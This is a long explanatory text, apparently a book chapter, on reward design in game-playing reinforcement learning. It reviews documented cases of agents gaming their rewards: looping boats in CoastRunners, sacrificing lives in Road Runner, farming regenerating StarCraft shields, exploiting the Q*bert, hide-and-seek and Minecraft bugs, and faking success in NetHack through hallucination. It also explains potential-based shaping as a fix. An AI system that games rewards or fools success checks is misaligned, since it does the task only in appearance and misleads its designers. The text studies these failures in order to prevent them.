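When a game gives the player several lives, the designer has to decide whether an episode ends at the first death or only when all the lives are gone. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) report in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that DQN and several later agents ended training episodes at the first death but used all the lives in tests. Ending at the first death can teach an agent to avoid dying, because death then cuts off all future rewards. It also gives the agent extra information about the game, which makes comparisons with other agents unfair. Machado and colleagues therefore recommended ending episodes only when the game is over.

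If the game continues after a death and the score doesn't fall, an agent can sacrifice a life to earn more points. *Trial without Error*, a 2017 paper by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues on using human supervisors to block dangerous actions during training, describes an example from the Atari game Road Runner. The agent learned to get itself killed near the end of the first level. It then replayed part of that level, where points were easy to earn, instead of moving on to the harder second level.

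An agent can score more by deliberately losing lives to replay a level, as an invented example shows. Suppose a player has three lives, earns 5,000 points each time it completes the first level, and earns 2,000 points per life on the second. Playing normally earns 5,000 + 3 × 2,000 = 11,000 points. An agent that dies twice at the end of the first level plays it three times for 15,000 points, then earns 2,000 on the second level with its last life, for a total of 17,000.

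Subtracting points for every death would not work here, because the normal player and the agent that dies on purpose both lose all three lives by the end and so receive the same penalty. Ending the episode at the first death does work, because the normal player then earns 7,000 points and the other agent earns 5,000. However, an agent trained this way learns to play with one life, so it may be too cautious in the full game, where sacrificing a life is sometimes good play.

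### Time limits

Some games have no natural end, and in others the agent finds a way to avoid reaching the end, as Murphy's program did by pausing Tetris. A time limit guarantees that every episode finishes, but it also affects what the score measures.

Toromanoff and colleagues found that some Atari studies stopped play after five minutes and others after 30. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score grows with the time available and is about six times higher under the longer limit. Different agents also get almost identical scores there, because they all play well until time runs out. Comparisons with people can be misleading too, since the human records took hours of play. Under a five-minute limit, the agent Rainbow beat none of the human world records in 58 games. It beat one with a 30-minute limit and three with no practical limit.

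Ecoffet and colleagues gave Go-Explore information about rooms, positions, levels and keys in Montezuma's Revenge. Its trained agents then averaged 1.7 million points, more than the human record of 1.2 million. The main obstacle to a higher score was the software's default limit of 400,000 frames, or nearly two hours of play. Without that limit, one agent often passed 40 million points after the equivalent of about 58 hours of play.

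Removing the time limit causes other problems. In BattleZone, an emulator fault sometimes left the agent stuck where even 20 hours of random moves brought no reward and didn't end the game. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore recommend ending an episode after five minutes without reward, with an overall limit of 100 hours in practice.

This rule also ends episodes in which the agent does nothing. Toromanoff and colleagues observe that agents learn to do nothing in both Pitfall and Tennis, with or without a time limit. Stopping the episode saves computing time but doesn't give the agent more reason to play, because it still receives 0 for doing nothing.

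The rule also would not stop the boat in the lagoon race from doing laps. The boat collects points every 30 steps, so it would never reach a limit on time without reward that was long enough to let a boat finish the race.

### Counting the points at the end

In some games the result depends on a count after the last move. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then usually agree which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them from capture, and remove them before counting. Computers can't easily rely on this agreement, so many computer matches use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone still on the board as alive. An empty area belongs to a player only if it doesn't touch any of the opponent's stones.

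*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program took a small corner of the board and scattered stones across the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo could have captured these stones but didn't. When the other program passed, KataGo often passed too, which ended the game. Most of KataGo's area touched an opposing stone, so it counted for neither player, and the small corner was enough to win. The attacking program won more than 99% of games against KataGo playing without search, but it lost to human amateurs.

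Some Go players objected that KataGo had lost on a technicality. Under the rules people normally use, the scattered stones would have been removed and KataGo would have won easily. Wang and colleagues replied that the rules were standard for computer Go and that KataGo had trained under them.

Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on the intended task. If the designer wants a program that plays Go as people do, the attack mostly reveals a difference between the scoring rules and that task. If the designer wants a program that wins under the stated rules, passing was a blunder, because KataGo could have captured the stones first. In both cases the attacker, not KataGo, exploited the rules to gain points, and KataGo failed to protect its own score.

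The researchers added a simple defence against the attack, which stops KataGo from passing until its territory is secure. They then trained a new attacker against the modified program. It got KataGo to surround a small group with a ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. This wins under human rules too, so the objection about scoring doesn't apply.

KataGo's developers later trained it on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three types of defence, including repeated training against new attackers. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained to beat them. Correcting the rule about passing removed one way for KataGo to lose but did not make it reliable in general.

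### The choices side by side

| Choice | Reason to use it | What it can cost | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only winning | Matches the task if winning is all that matters | Weak play when far ahead or behind | AlphaGo's careless-looking moves |
| Reward the winning margin | Every point matters throughout the game | The agent may risk a safe win for a bigger one | The choice between two Go moves |
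| Use the in-game score | Rewards progress long before a win | The agent may collect points instead of progressing | NetHack entries that stayed on the top levels |
| Clip rewards | The same settings work in many games | Large and small rewards look the same | Ms. Pac-Man agent indifferent to ghosts |
| Pay for novelty | Encourages exploration when rewards are rare | Random changes can pay forever | Pokémon agent watching water and flowers |
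| Charge for each step | Encourages short routes | Ending the game early can score best | The jump into the pit |
| Continue after a death | Matches the full game | Lives become something to spend | Road Runner agent replaying the first level |
| Limit playing time | Every episode ends | Hides differences between good agents | Atlantis agents with nearly equal scores |
| Count every stone as alive | Needs no agreement between players | The result can differ from the one people expect | KataGo passing too early |

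## Points that can be collected repeatedly

An agent that can earn the same points repeatedly may never have a reason to do anything else. This was part of the problem with the NetHack players that stayed near the surface and the Road Runner agent that replayed its first level. The best-known case is CoastRunners, the boat-racing game on which the invented lagoon race is based.

### CoastRunners

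In 2016 one of the games the AI company OpenAI used to test Universe, its software for training agents and measuring their play, was CoastRunners, a web game in which boats race round a course. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for making progress. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, explains that most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats.

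OpenAI included the boat-racing game CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. The trained agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

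According to OpenAI, circling in the lagoon scored more points than a boat could earn by completing the course normally. More exploration would therefore not have led an agent that maximises points to finish the course instead.

OpenAI suggested that agents could learn by imitating people, most of whom would try to finish the race, or from people's ratings of whole episodes of play. It also suggested training an agent on many similar games, so that it could infer that the goal of a race is to finish. OpenAI warned that such inferences can go wrong. For example, an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant even where it is dangerous.

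### How large the finishing bonus must be

The post gives neither the point values in CoastRunners nor the agent's discount factor, but in the lagoon race all the numbers are known. A lap pays 30 points after 30 steps, and the finish pays B points after 200. With no time limit, lapping forever is worth

30γ³⁰ + 30γ⁶⁰ + 30γ⁹⁰ + … = 30γ³⁰ / (1 − γ³⁰)

and finishing at once is worth γ²⁰⁰ · B. (As before, both figures include one extra step of discounting, which doesn't affect the comparison.) Finishing scores better only if

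B > 30 / (γ¹⁷⁰ · (1 − γ³⁰))

| Discount factor γ | Value of lapping forever | Value of finishing | Finishing wins if B is above about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 36 | 0.018 × B | 2,047 |
| 0.99 | 85 | 0.134 × B | 636 |
| 0.995 | 185 | 0.367 × B | 504 |
| 0.999 | 985 | 0.819 × B | 1,203 |
| 0.9999 | 9,985 | 0.980 × B | 10,186 |

A more patient agent can be harder to draw to a distant finish, because the boat gives up all its future laps when it ends the game. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the finish worth about six times as much at the exit, but it makes lapping forever worth more than 11 times as much. If B is 1,000, the best policy is to finish when γ = 0.99 and to lap forever when γ = 0.999.

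A very impatient agent also needs a large bonus, because it heavily discounts the distant finish. The threshold grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Its minimum is about 502 points, at a γ of roughly 0.995, so if B is 500, finishing is not the best choice at any discount factor.

Doing a few laps before finishing is never better than both finishing immediately and lapping forever. Each extra lap adds its points but delays B by 30 steps. It is worthwhile only if lapping forever beats finishing immediately, and in that case the next lap is worthwhile too. By contrast, the undiscounted search with a limited lookahead kept planning one last lap before the finish.

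### The boat-race gridworld

An agent can learn an exploit even if it scores no higher than the intended play. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built a version of CoastRunners on a small grid. The boat moves one cell at a time around a closed track, and some cells have arrows that point clockwise. It gains 3 points whenever it enters an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 point on every step. An episode lasts 100 steps.

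The intended task is to go round the track as fast as possible. However, the boat can keep stepping backwards off an arrow cell and forwards onto it again. In 100 steps, this earns 50 × 3 = 150 points and loses 100, for a total of 50, the same as driving round the track. The penalty of 1 point per step doesn't discourage the exploit, because the boat can't end the episode early.

Leike and colleagues trained two agents on the game: Rainbow, which is based on DQN, and A2C, which uses policy gradients. Each trained for a million steps in 20 runs, and the researchers discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both agents learned to collect high rewards by moving back and forth. They did badly on clockwise progress round the track, a measure that they never received. They may have learned this strategy because two alternating moves are easier to find by accident than a whole lap.

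Leike and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem unfair to call this a failure, since the rewards give the agent no reason to prefer driving round. They reply that designers are likely to give incomplete rewards in practice too, and that an agent should ideally follow the intention behind a reward.

In this small game, the designer can fix the reward by subtracting 3 points whenever the boat leaves an arrow cell backwards. Each back-and-forth movement then loses 2 points overall, while driving clockwise earns as much as before.

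### Shields that grow back

In StarCraft II, a real-time war game, some agents learned to keep their enemies alive. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a widely used set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit. The goal is to win as many battles as possible, and one reward option is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The default is a *shaping reward*, which gives extra points for intermediate steps to make learning faster. Agents get points for damaging and killing enemy units, plus a bonus for winning.

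*Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models* (2022) gives an agent 10 points for each kill and 200 for wiping out the enemy, in addition to the reward for damage. It then rescales the rewards so that the maximum is 20 per episode. This maximum holds only if the enemy can take a fixed amount of damage. But units from the Protoss faction have shields that slowly recover, so an agent can earn points by damaging the same shield repeatedly.

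*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a battle in which the agents control three Stalkers against five enemy Zealots. Both are Protoss units, whose shields can recover after damage. Stalkers can shoot from a distance but lose in close combat, so a good strategy is to shoot, retreat and shoot again. After a short period of training, the agents won almost every battle. Later in training, their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. The researchers concluded that the agents had apparently learned to let the Zealots' shields recover so that they could collect the damage points again.

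If a battle has a time limit, the highest-scoring plan may be to wear down the shields for as long as possible and kill the enemies just before the end. Similarly, the boat with 1,000 steps does 26 laps before it finishes. Agents that wait too long miss a victory they could have had earlier, which could explain the unstable win rate.

*Growing Action Spaces* (2019) uses a reward meant to make winning worth more than causing damage. It gives up to 1 point for damage, measured as a share of the enemy's starting health, up to 4 for kills, and 8 for winning. Running out of time counts as a loss. If enemy units could recover health and the agents received points for removing it again, the agents could exceed the 1-point limit and earn more than 8 points from damage alone.

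### The bicycle and the ball

Shaping rewards often give an agent points for getting closer to a goal. Dharna and colleagues note that these rewards can make an otherwise intractable task learnable, but also replace the true objective with a proxy. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning points on each circle while it headed towards the goal.

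Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem in a set of seminar slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, with a row of four positions leading to a goal. The agent gets 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every other move. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, except the last. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point. Without discounting, the agent can always increase its total by going forward and back once more before it goes to the goal.

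Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same danger for a soccer robot that receives a shaping reward for getting the ball. The points for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring. For example, if a touch earned 1 point and a goal earned 100, a robot that touched the ball twice a second would collect 100 points every 50 seconds without shooting.

One way to prevent this is to limit how much each kind of shaping can earn in a game. Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, did this for a simulated soccer team in the RoboCup competition. Their programs did not use reinforcement learning. They evolved through repeated selection and variation, guided by a score with several components:

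- Getting near the ball could improve a player's score by at most a thousandth of a point.
- Kicking the ball could improve it by at most a hundredth.
- Each goal counted for a whole point.
- Winning counted for 20 points more than a draw and 30 more than a loss.

Andre and Teller designed each component of the reward to outweigh all the lesser ones combined. A team that couldn't yet score still earned something for approaching the ball, but once it learned to score, the smaller rewards hardly mattered. The team finished mid-table at RoboCup-98 with a win, a draw and a loss. An offside trap that had evolved in games against the previous year's champions helped it draw with the team that won the group.

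### Potential-based shaping

A designer can also make loops unprofitable by taking points back when the agent loses progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general form of shaping that does this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. When a move takes the agent from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

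F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The designer adds this extra reward to the base reward, which is what the agent would receive without shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policies are the same with or without the extra reward, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

To see why, take any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

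The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The γ²Φ(s₂) from the second bracket cancels with the third, and so on. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After n moves, it leaves only

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In an endless game, the first term shrinks to 0 if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a game that ends, the designer removes the term by setting the potential of every final state to 0. The extra rewards therefore add −Φ(s₀) to the return, whichever moves the agent makes. This changes every policy's return from a given state by the same amount, so it can't change which policy is best.

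Klassen shows the same result using the Bellman equation, Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ · max Q*(s′, a′)]. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max(Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the game with shaping, where Q* − Φ is the value of each move. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every move in state s, so the best move remains the best. The same subtraction applies to the values under any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal.

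The requirement that final states have zero potential is easy to overlook. If their potentials differed, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) would make some endings more rewarding than others. When the agent reaches a final state, the shaping reward must therefore subtract whatever potential the agent has built up. The same applies when the game ends because of a time limit that is part of its rules.

In Klassen's example with four positions, the potentials could be 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward then earns 3 extra points and a move back loses 3, so an agent that goes forward and back loses 2 points overall, as it did without shaping. For the StarCraft agents, the potential could be minus the enemy's remaining health and shields. Without discounting, the agents would gain points for damaging a shield and lose the same number as it recovered.

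Ng and colleagues also showed that this is the only form of added reward that is safe when the designer knows nothing more about the game. Any other form can make a worse policy score best. *Reward Shaping*, an online chapter, traces the basic result, that this form is safe, to work by Porteus in 1975. It adds that the converse, that no other form is safe in general, depends on an assumption about which transitions between states are possible. In a particular game, a bonus of another form may do no harm. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later described all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

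The theorem doesn't specify which potential will help the agent learn. Klassen notes that the ideal choice is the value of each state under the best policy, because every state then has a value of 0 in the shaped game and the agent no longer has to learn about distant rewards. A designer rarely knows these values but may be able to estimate them. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid where each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential was minus a rough estimate of the number of steps remaining, calculated by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8. In another test, the potential used the number of flags the agent had already collected in the required order.

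### Shaping the lagoon race

Suppose γ is 0.99 and B is 1,000, so the points favour finishing, but the boat is very unlikely to reach the finish line by chance. The designer tries to help by giving it 30 points for every step towards the line.

When the boat is one step from the finish line, crossing it is worth 0.99 × 1,030, or about 1,020. Repeatedly moving one step back and one step forward is worth about 1,478, so that is now the best policy.

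With potential-based shaping, the designer could set

Φ(s) = 1,000 × 0.99ᵈ

where d is the number of steps left to the line, and set Φ to 0 once the game is over. The potential is 134 at the exit and rises to 990 one step before the line. A step forward gives an extra reward of 0, because the higher potential of the next state exactly makes up for the discount. A step back costs about 2% of the current potential.

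A lap brings the boat back to the exit, so the lap's extra rewards add up to 0.74 × 134 − 134, or about −34.9. This loss is larger than the gain from the lap's 30 points, which are worth 22.2 after discounting. The first lap raised the estimate for lapping to 11.1 in the earlier Q-learning example, but with shaping it lowers the estimate to about −6, so the boat chooses the untried run to the finish.

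On the way there, the estimate for each step forward stays at 0. If the boat turns back at some point, the estimate for turning back there becomes negative, so the boat doesn't do it there again. It can turn back at most once at each of the 199 points along the route, so it reaches the line within 598 steps. Without shaping, a boat that moved at random needed about 10⁶⁰ attempts.

This works so well because the designer has put the correct value of finishing into the potential. With a less accurate potential, the boat might learn more slowly, but the best policy would still be to finish.

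### When the base reward is wrong

The theorem also means that potential-based shaping can't repair a base reward that favours the wrong behaviour. If B is only 300, lapping is the best policy in the original lagoon race. Adding the same potential as before lowers every return from the exit by 134 and leaves lapping ahead:

| Finishing bonus B | Plan | Return without shaping | Return with shaping |
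|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Finish at once | 134 | 0 |
| 1,000 | Lap forever | 85 | −49 |
| 300 | Finish at once | 40 | −94 |
| 300 | Lap forever | 85 | −49 |

Early in training, the boat with the smaller bonus may head for the finish, because the shaping makes its first laps look bad. A designer who stopped watching at that point could wrongly conclude the problem was solved. If the boat explores enough and keeps learning, it returns to lapping.

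An experiment with a cleaning robot shows the same limit. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The robot was meant to carry the dirt to the bin, but its reward came from a sensor that counted cells that didn't look dirty. The robot could raise this count by covering dirt with a rug. Osei trained a DQN agent on this reward for 500 episodes, with potential-based shaping to guide it towards the dirt and the bin. The final policy reached a sensor score of 23 out of 24, covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin.

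The sensor gave the two strategies almost equal scores. In tests on 20 random layouts, a hand-written program that covered the dirt averaged 24.0, and one that delivered it averaged 23.9. The shaping preserved this near-tie, as the theorem implies, and the agent learned the easier strategy.

The boat-race gridworld needs a change to its base reward too. Leike and colleagues note that its loophole can be understood as a result of the arrow rewards not being potential-based. But a potential that depended only on the boat's position couldn't reward laps either, because a lap ends where it began and, without discounting, its extra rewards would add up to 0. Penalising backward moves does reward laps, and it works because clockwise progress is the intended task.

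In the lagoon race, the designer could stop rewarding laps and keep only the finishing bonus, B, as the base reward. Finishing would then be the best policy for any positive B, and a potential could guide the boat to the finish line without changing that. In CoastRunners, where points came from the targets, the designer would first have to add a reward for finishing.

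## Bugs and gaps in the game

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops between platforms, avoids enemies and completes a level by landing on every platform. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes two agents that found other ways to score.

One agent collected a few points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it, then jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life too, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could keep repeating this.

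The other agent completed the first level and then hopped around, seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the score rose quickly, reaching almost a million points before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't know why this happens.

The agent that baited enemies followed the rules of Q\*bert, which reward killing an enemy more than the designer would want, whereas the blinking platforms are a malfunction. Dharna and colleagues separate these two kinds of reward hacking because they usually need different repairs. The designer has to change the points if they reward the wrong thing, as they did when StarCraft agents let enemy shields grow back, but usually has to change the game itself if it allows something the designer thought impossible.

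### A million points in Q\*bert

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained their agents with an *evolution strategy*, a method that improves a policy by repeated variation and selection. In each round, their program made 798 slightly altered copies of a neural network and had each copy play one game. It then combined the 50 highest-scoring copies into the next network, weighting higher scorers more heavily. The method uses only the final score of each game. It doesn't estimate the value of states, work out which moves earned the points or discount later rewards.

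This may have made the glitch easier to find. A copy that set off the blinking platforms by luck would have gone to the top of the ranking, even if it could rarely do so again.

The trained agent was unreliable. It scored low in 22 of 30 test games, although the network was the same each time and only the starting conditions varied. Its average was 263,242 points, but it probably never scored close to that in any single game. Eight games at about 970,000 points and 22 at a few thousand would give roughly this average. Two further training runs with the same method averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points.

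Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't report a fix, and a bug whose cause is unknown can't easily be corrected. A designer could still end the episode whenever a completed level doesn't lead to the next one.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams of agents trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. On each step, the hiders gain 1 point if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers can't move and neither team scores. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

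The researchers hoped that competition would lead the agents to use the objects as tools, but the hiders first found a way to avoid the contest. Dharna and colleagues report that the earliest version of the game had no outer boundary, so the hiders won every game by picking up a wall, holding it in front of them and backing away from the seekers forever. The researchers added walls around the play area and a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside it.

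Staying hidden instead of being seen is worth 2 points per step, so five steps of successful escape would offset a single 10-point penalty. To discourage running away for long, the penalty has to apply on every step outside.

With the boundary in place, the teams developed the kind of play the researchers wanted. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders built shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb in. The hiders then learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the room and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last new strategy.

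After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began to surf. They brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter, where they could see inside. This works because the simulator lets an agent apply a force to itself even when it isn't standing on the ground. If the agent is also gripping the box beneath it, the box moves too. A real person standing on a crate can't drag it along, because their feet push the crate back as hard as they pull it forward.

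The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built a shelter. This only partly worked, because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. The average reward for hiders kept falling even after they had learned this defence.

The hiders also exploited the physics. In a blog post that Dharna and colleagues quote, the researchers explain that hiders could force a ramp through the wall by pushing it into a corner at the right angle. A ramp outside the room is more useful to the hiders than a locked one, because the seekers can't climb it to start surfing. The direct fix would be to correct how the simulator handles collisions. Baker and colleagues leave the wider problem of building environments without such flaws to future research.

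### The software around the game

Some gaps are in the software that connects the agent to the game. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers behind the StarCraft battles described earlier, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without shaping rewards. The rewards kept rising, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled the units. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over, which was fairly good at winning.

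The victories were real and the agents received the correct reward, but the reward was the same whether the agent or the built-in player had done the fighting. The researchers fixed the software so that the built-in player no longer took over at the boundary.

A gap can also make good play earn a large negative reward. In the Atari games Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender, the score goes back to zero when it reaches a million. On a six-digit counter, an agent with 999,900 points that earns 200 more ends up with 100. The reward is the change in the score, so the agent receives −999,800.

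Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent's scores in Asterix rose to a million and then varied at random between zero and a million. Published results for two other agents, Ape-X and Rainbow, show the same pattern. Toromanoff's agent was playing almost perfectly, but the game's counter goes back to zero at a million, so the reported score depended mainly on how far the counter had got since it last reset. A weaker agent can therefore appear to beat a stronger one.

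If the designer clips rewards, the huge loss counts as only −1 in training and has little effect on what the agent learns. With unclipped and undiscounted rewards, the agent would get the highest return by stopping just short of a million points. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend ignoring any reward below −1,000, because they found no genuine loss that large in the 61 games they tested.

### Successes that only look real

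A program that awards points for an achievement has to detect it from something observable. OpenAI researchers first used online videos to train an agent to imitate people playing Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and making tools from them. They then rewarded the agent for obtaining items on the way to harder goals such as finding a diamond.

Dharna and colleagues explain how the agent obtained items in Minecraft without making them. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item appears in the inventory without using any materials. This phantom item is useless, and Minecraft doesn't record it as crafted, but the reward program only checked the inventory, so it gave the agent points for the item.

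This shortcut kept the agent from earning larger rewards later, because those required a wooden pickaxe, which can't be made with a phantom crafting table. The problem did not appear when the researchers started from a model trained only on the first few minutes of human games, in which players nearly always make basic tools. They suspect that this model was good enough at real crafting to reach the later rewards, which made the shortcut a poor choice. The designer could also prevent the shortcut by rewarding only items that Minecraft records as crafted.

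A NetHack agent found a more elaborate way to fake success. Its task was to find the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) gave the agent 50 points for reaching her and an additional reward based on a language model's judgement. The language model compared pairs of game messages, such as "The door opens.", and chose the more promising one. The researchers then trained a network to turn these preferences into rewards.

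The agent reached the Oracle far more often than earlier agents trained without human demonstrations, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to do the following:

1. Survive for thousands of steps until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill the mold and eat it, which causes hallucinations.
3. Find another monster and stay near it without attacking, even if it attacks first.
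4. Wait until the hallucination makes the monster look like the Oracle.

The software judging the task checked only whether a character next to the agent looked like the Oracle, so it declared the task complete. Klissarov and colleagues report a success rate of about 30%, while the later account by Dharna and colleagues gives 40%.

Agents trained only on the 50-point reward did not find this trick, probably because they couldn't survive long enough. With the language model's reward added, the agent learned to stay alive and could then exploit the faulty check. Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can lead to an exploit when combined.

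They also tested a repaired version of the task, in which reaching the Oracle counts only if the agent isn't hallucinating. The method still worked fairly well, but it succeeded less often. In another experiment, they kept the faulty check but reworded the language model's instructions without really changing their meaning, and the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. An agent that plays as intended is therefore weak evidence that the game has no gap, because a small change in training can lead the next agent to find one.

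### Why the line is blurred

The NetHack case is hard to classify as a faulty game or a faulty reward. Hallucination works as NetHack's designers intended, and so does the 50-point reward for a real success. The mistake is in the check for success, which the researchers could describe as part of the game or part of the reward. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two fuzzy because the rewards and the rules of the game together define the task.

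Most of these exploits can be repaired on either side:

| Exploit | Change to the game or its software | Change to the points |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders run away forever | Build walls around the play area (done) | Penalise leaving it (done) |
| Seekers surf on boxes | Let agents push themselves only when on the ground | Give seekers no points while they ride a box |
| StarCraft agents hand over control | Stop the built-in player taking over (done) | Penalise each handover |
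| Minecraft agent collects phantom items | Correct the recipe book | Reward only items recorded as crafted |
| NetHack agent hallucinates the Oracle | Remove hallucination from the game | Count success only without hallucination (tested) |
| Atari score returns to zero | Keep a separate running total | Ignore losses of more than 1,000 points (recommended) |

Dharna and colleagues point out that if the StarCraft researchers had penalised handovers instead of preventing them, the case would have counted as a faulty reward. The agents' behaviour would have been the same, so the label depends as much on the chosen fix as on the exploit.

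Penalising an exploit leaves it available, so the penalty works only if it outweighs the gain. Changing the game can remove the exploit completely, but may also remove legitimate play. NetHack without hallucination, for example, would be a slightly different and easier game.

Krakovna and colleagues avoid having to separate bugs from gaps in the game by treating the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. They describe simulator bugs as a failure of abstraction, in which the designer has made a wrong assumption about how the simulated world works. Designers often make such assumptions unconsciously. For example, nobody had considered that StarCraft agents might win by leaving the battle.

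### Exploiting a learned model

An agent that trains inside a learned model of a game can also exploit mistakes in the model that don't exist in the game itself.

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent in a learned model of a scene from Doom, a shooting game in which monsters throw fireballs. Dharna and colleagues describe the system as having three parts. One network compressed each image into a short list of numbers, and another learned to predict how these numbers would change. A much smaller network, the controller, then learned to choose moves using only the predictions, so it didn't need to play the real game while an evolution strategy trained it.

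The controller got a high score in the model, but in some attempts the monsters never fired. It had found ways of moving that kept the predicted fireballs from appearing, or could make them disappear as they began to form. Real Doom doesn't work like this, so the strategy was useless there.

The controller's access to the model made such tricks easier to find. A human player sees only the screen, but the controller also received the internal numbers the model used to predict the next moment. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The controller could learn which movements would change those numbers so that the model predicted no fireballs.

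A program can choose a bad policy even when its learned model is accurate on average. Suppose it uses the model to compare 10,000 policies. For 9,990 of them, the model predicts the score correctly, and none scores more than 700. The other ten lead to situations missing from the model's training data, and the model predicts 2,000 points for each when they would really score 200. If the designer tested the model on policies picked at random, it would be right 99.9% of the time. But the program picks the policy with the highest predicted score, so it will choose one of the ten that would score only 200.

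Optimising against a model favours policies that the model overestimates, the same effect that causes overestimation in Q-learning. If the model predicts too high a score for a bad policy, the program selects it. Predicting too low a score for a good policy has less effect on the result, because the program selects the next best policy instead.

The lagoon race shows how a gap in the training data can cause this. Suppose the boat can also turn round early in a lap and be back at the exit after ten steps, without having reached any bonuses. This earns nothing in the real game. But if the model has learned only from complete laps, it may predict 30 points whenever the boat arrives at the exit from the lagoon. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the program compares the following plans:

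| Plan for 100 steps | Points the model predicts | Points in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| Three full laps | 90 | 90 |
| Ten early turns | 300 | 0 |

The program chooses the early turns. Before it had the learned model, it at least collected the bonuses, but now it earns nothing.

When an agent trains in the real game, it soon stops using a strategy that earns no points. Inside a fixed model, it can keep using that strategy because the model keeps predicting points for it. The designer can correct this by running the new policy in the real game, adding the results to the training data and retraining both the model and the policy. This usually takes several rounds, because each new policy may reach situations that are still missing from the data. MuZero does something similar throughout its training.

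### Whether an exploit is a fault

Finding a loophole can be a good result for researchers who are testing a learning algorithm. Chrabaszcz and colleagues gave their algorithm the sole goal of raising the score, and they list its discovery of the Q\*bert bug among their paper's contributions, as evidence that a simple method from the 1970s can find new solutions and reach unprecedented scores.

This defence is convincing about the algorithm's ability to find high scores, but much less so about skill at the game. The best network from a rival evolution strategy averaged 12,775 points in Q\*bert, about a twentieth of the exploiting agent's average. From the averages alone, the exploiting agent would seem far better at Q\*bert, but in most games its strategy failed and it got a low score.

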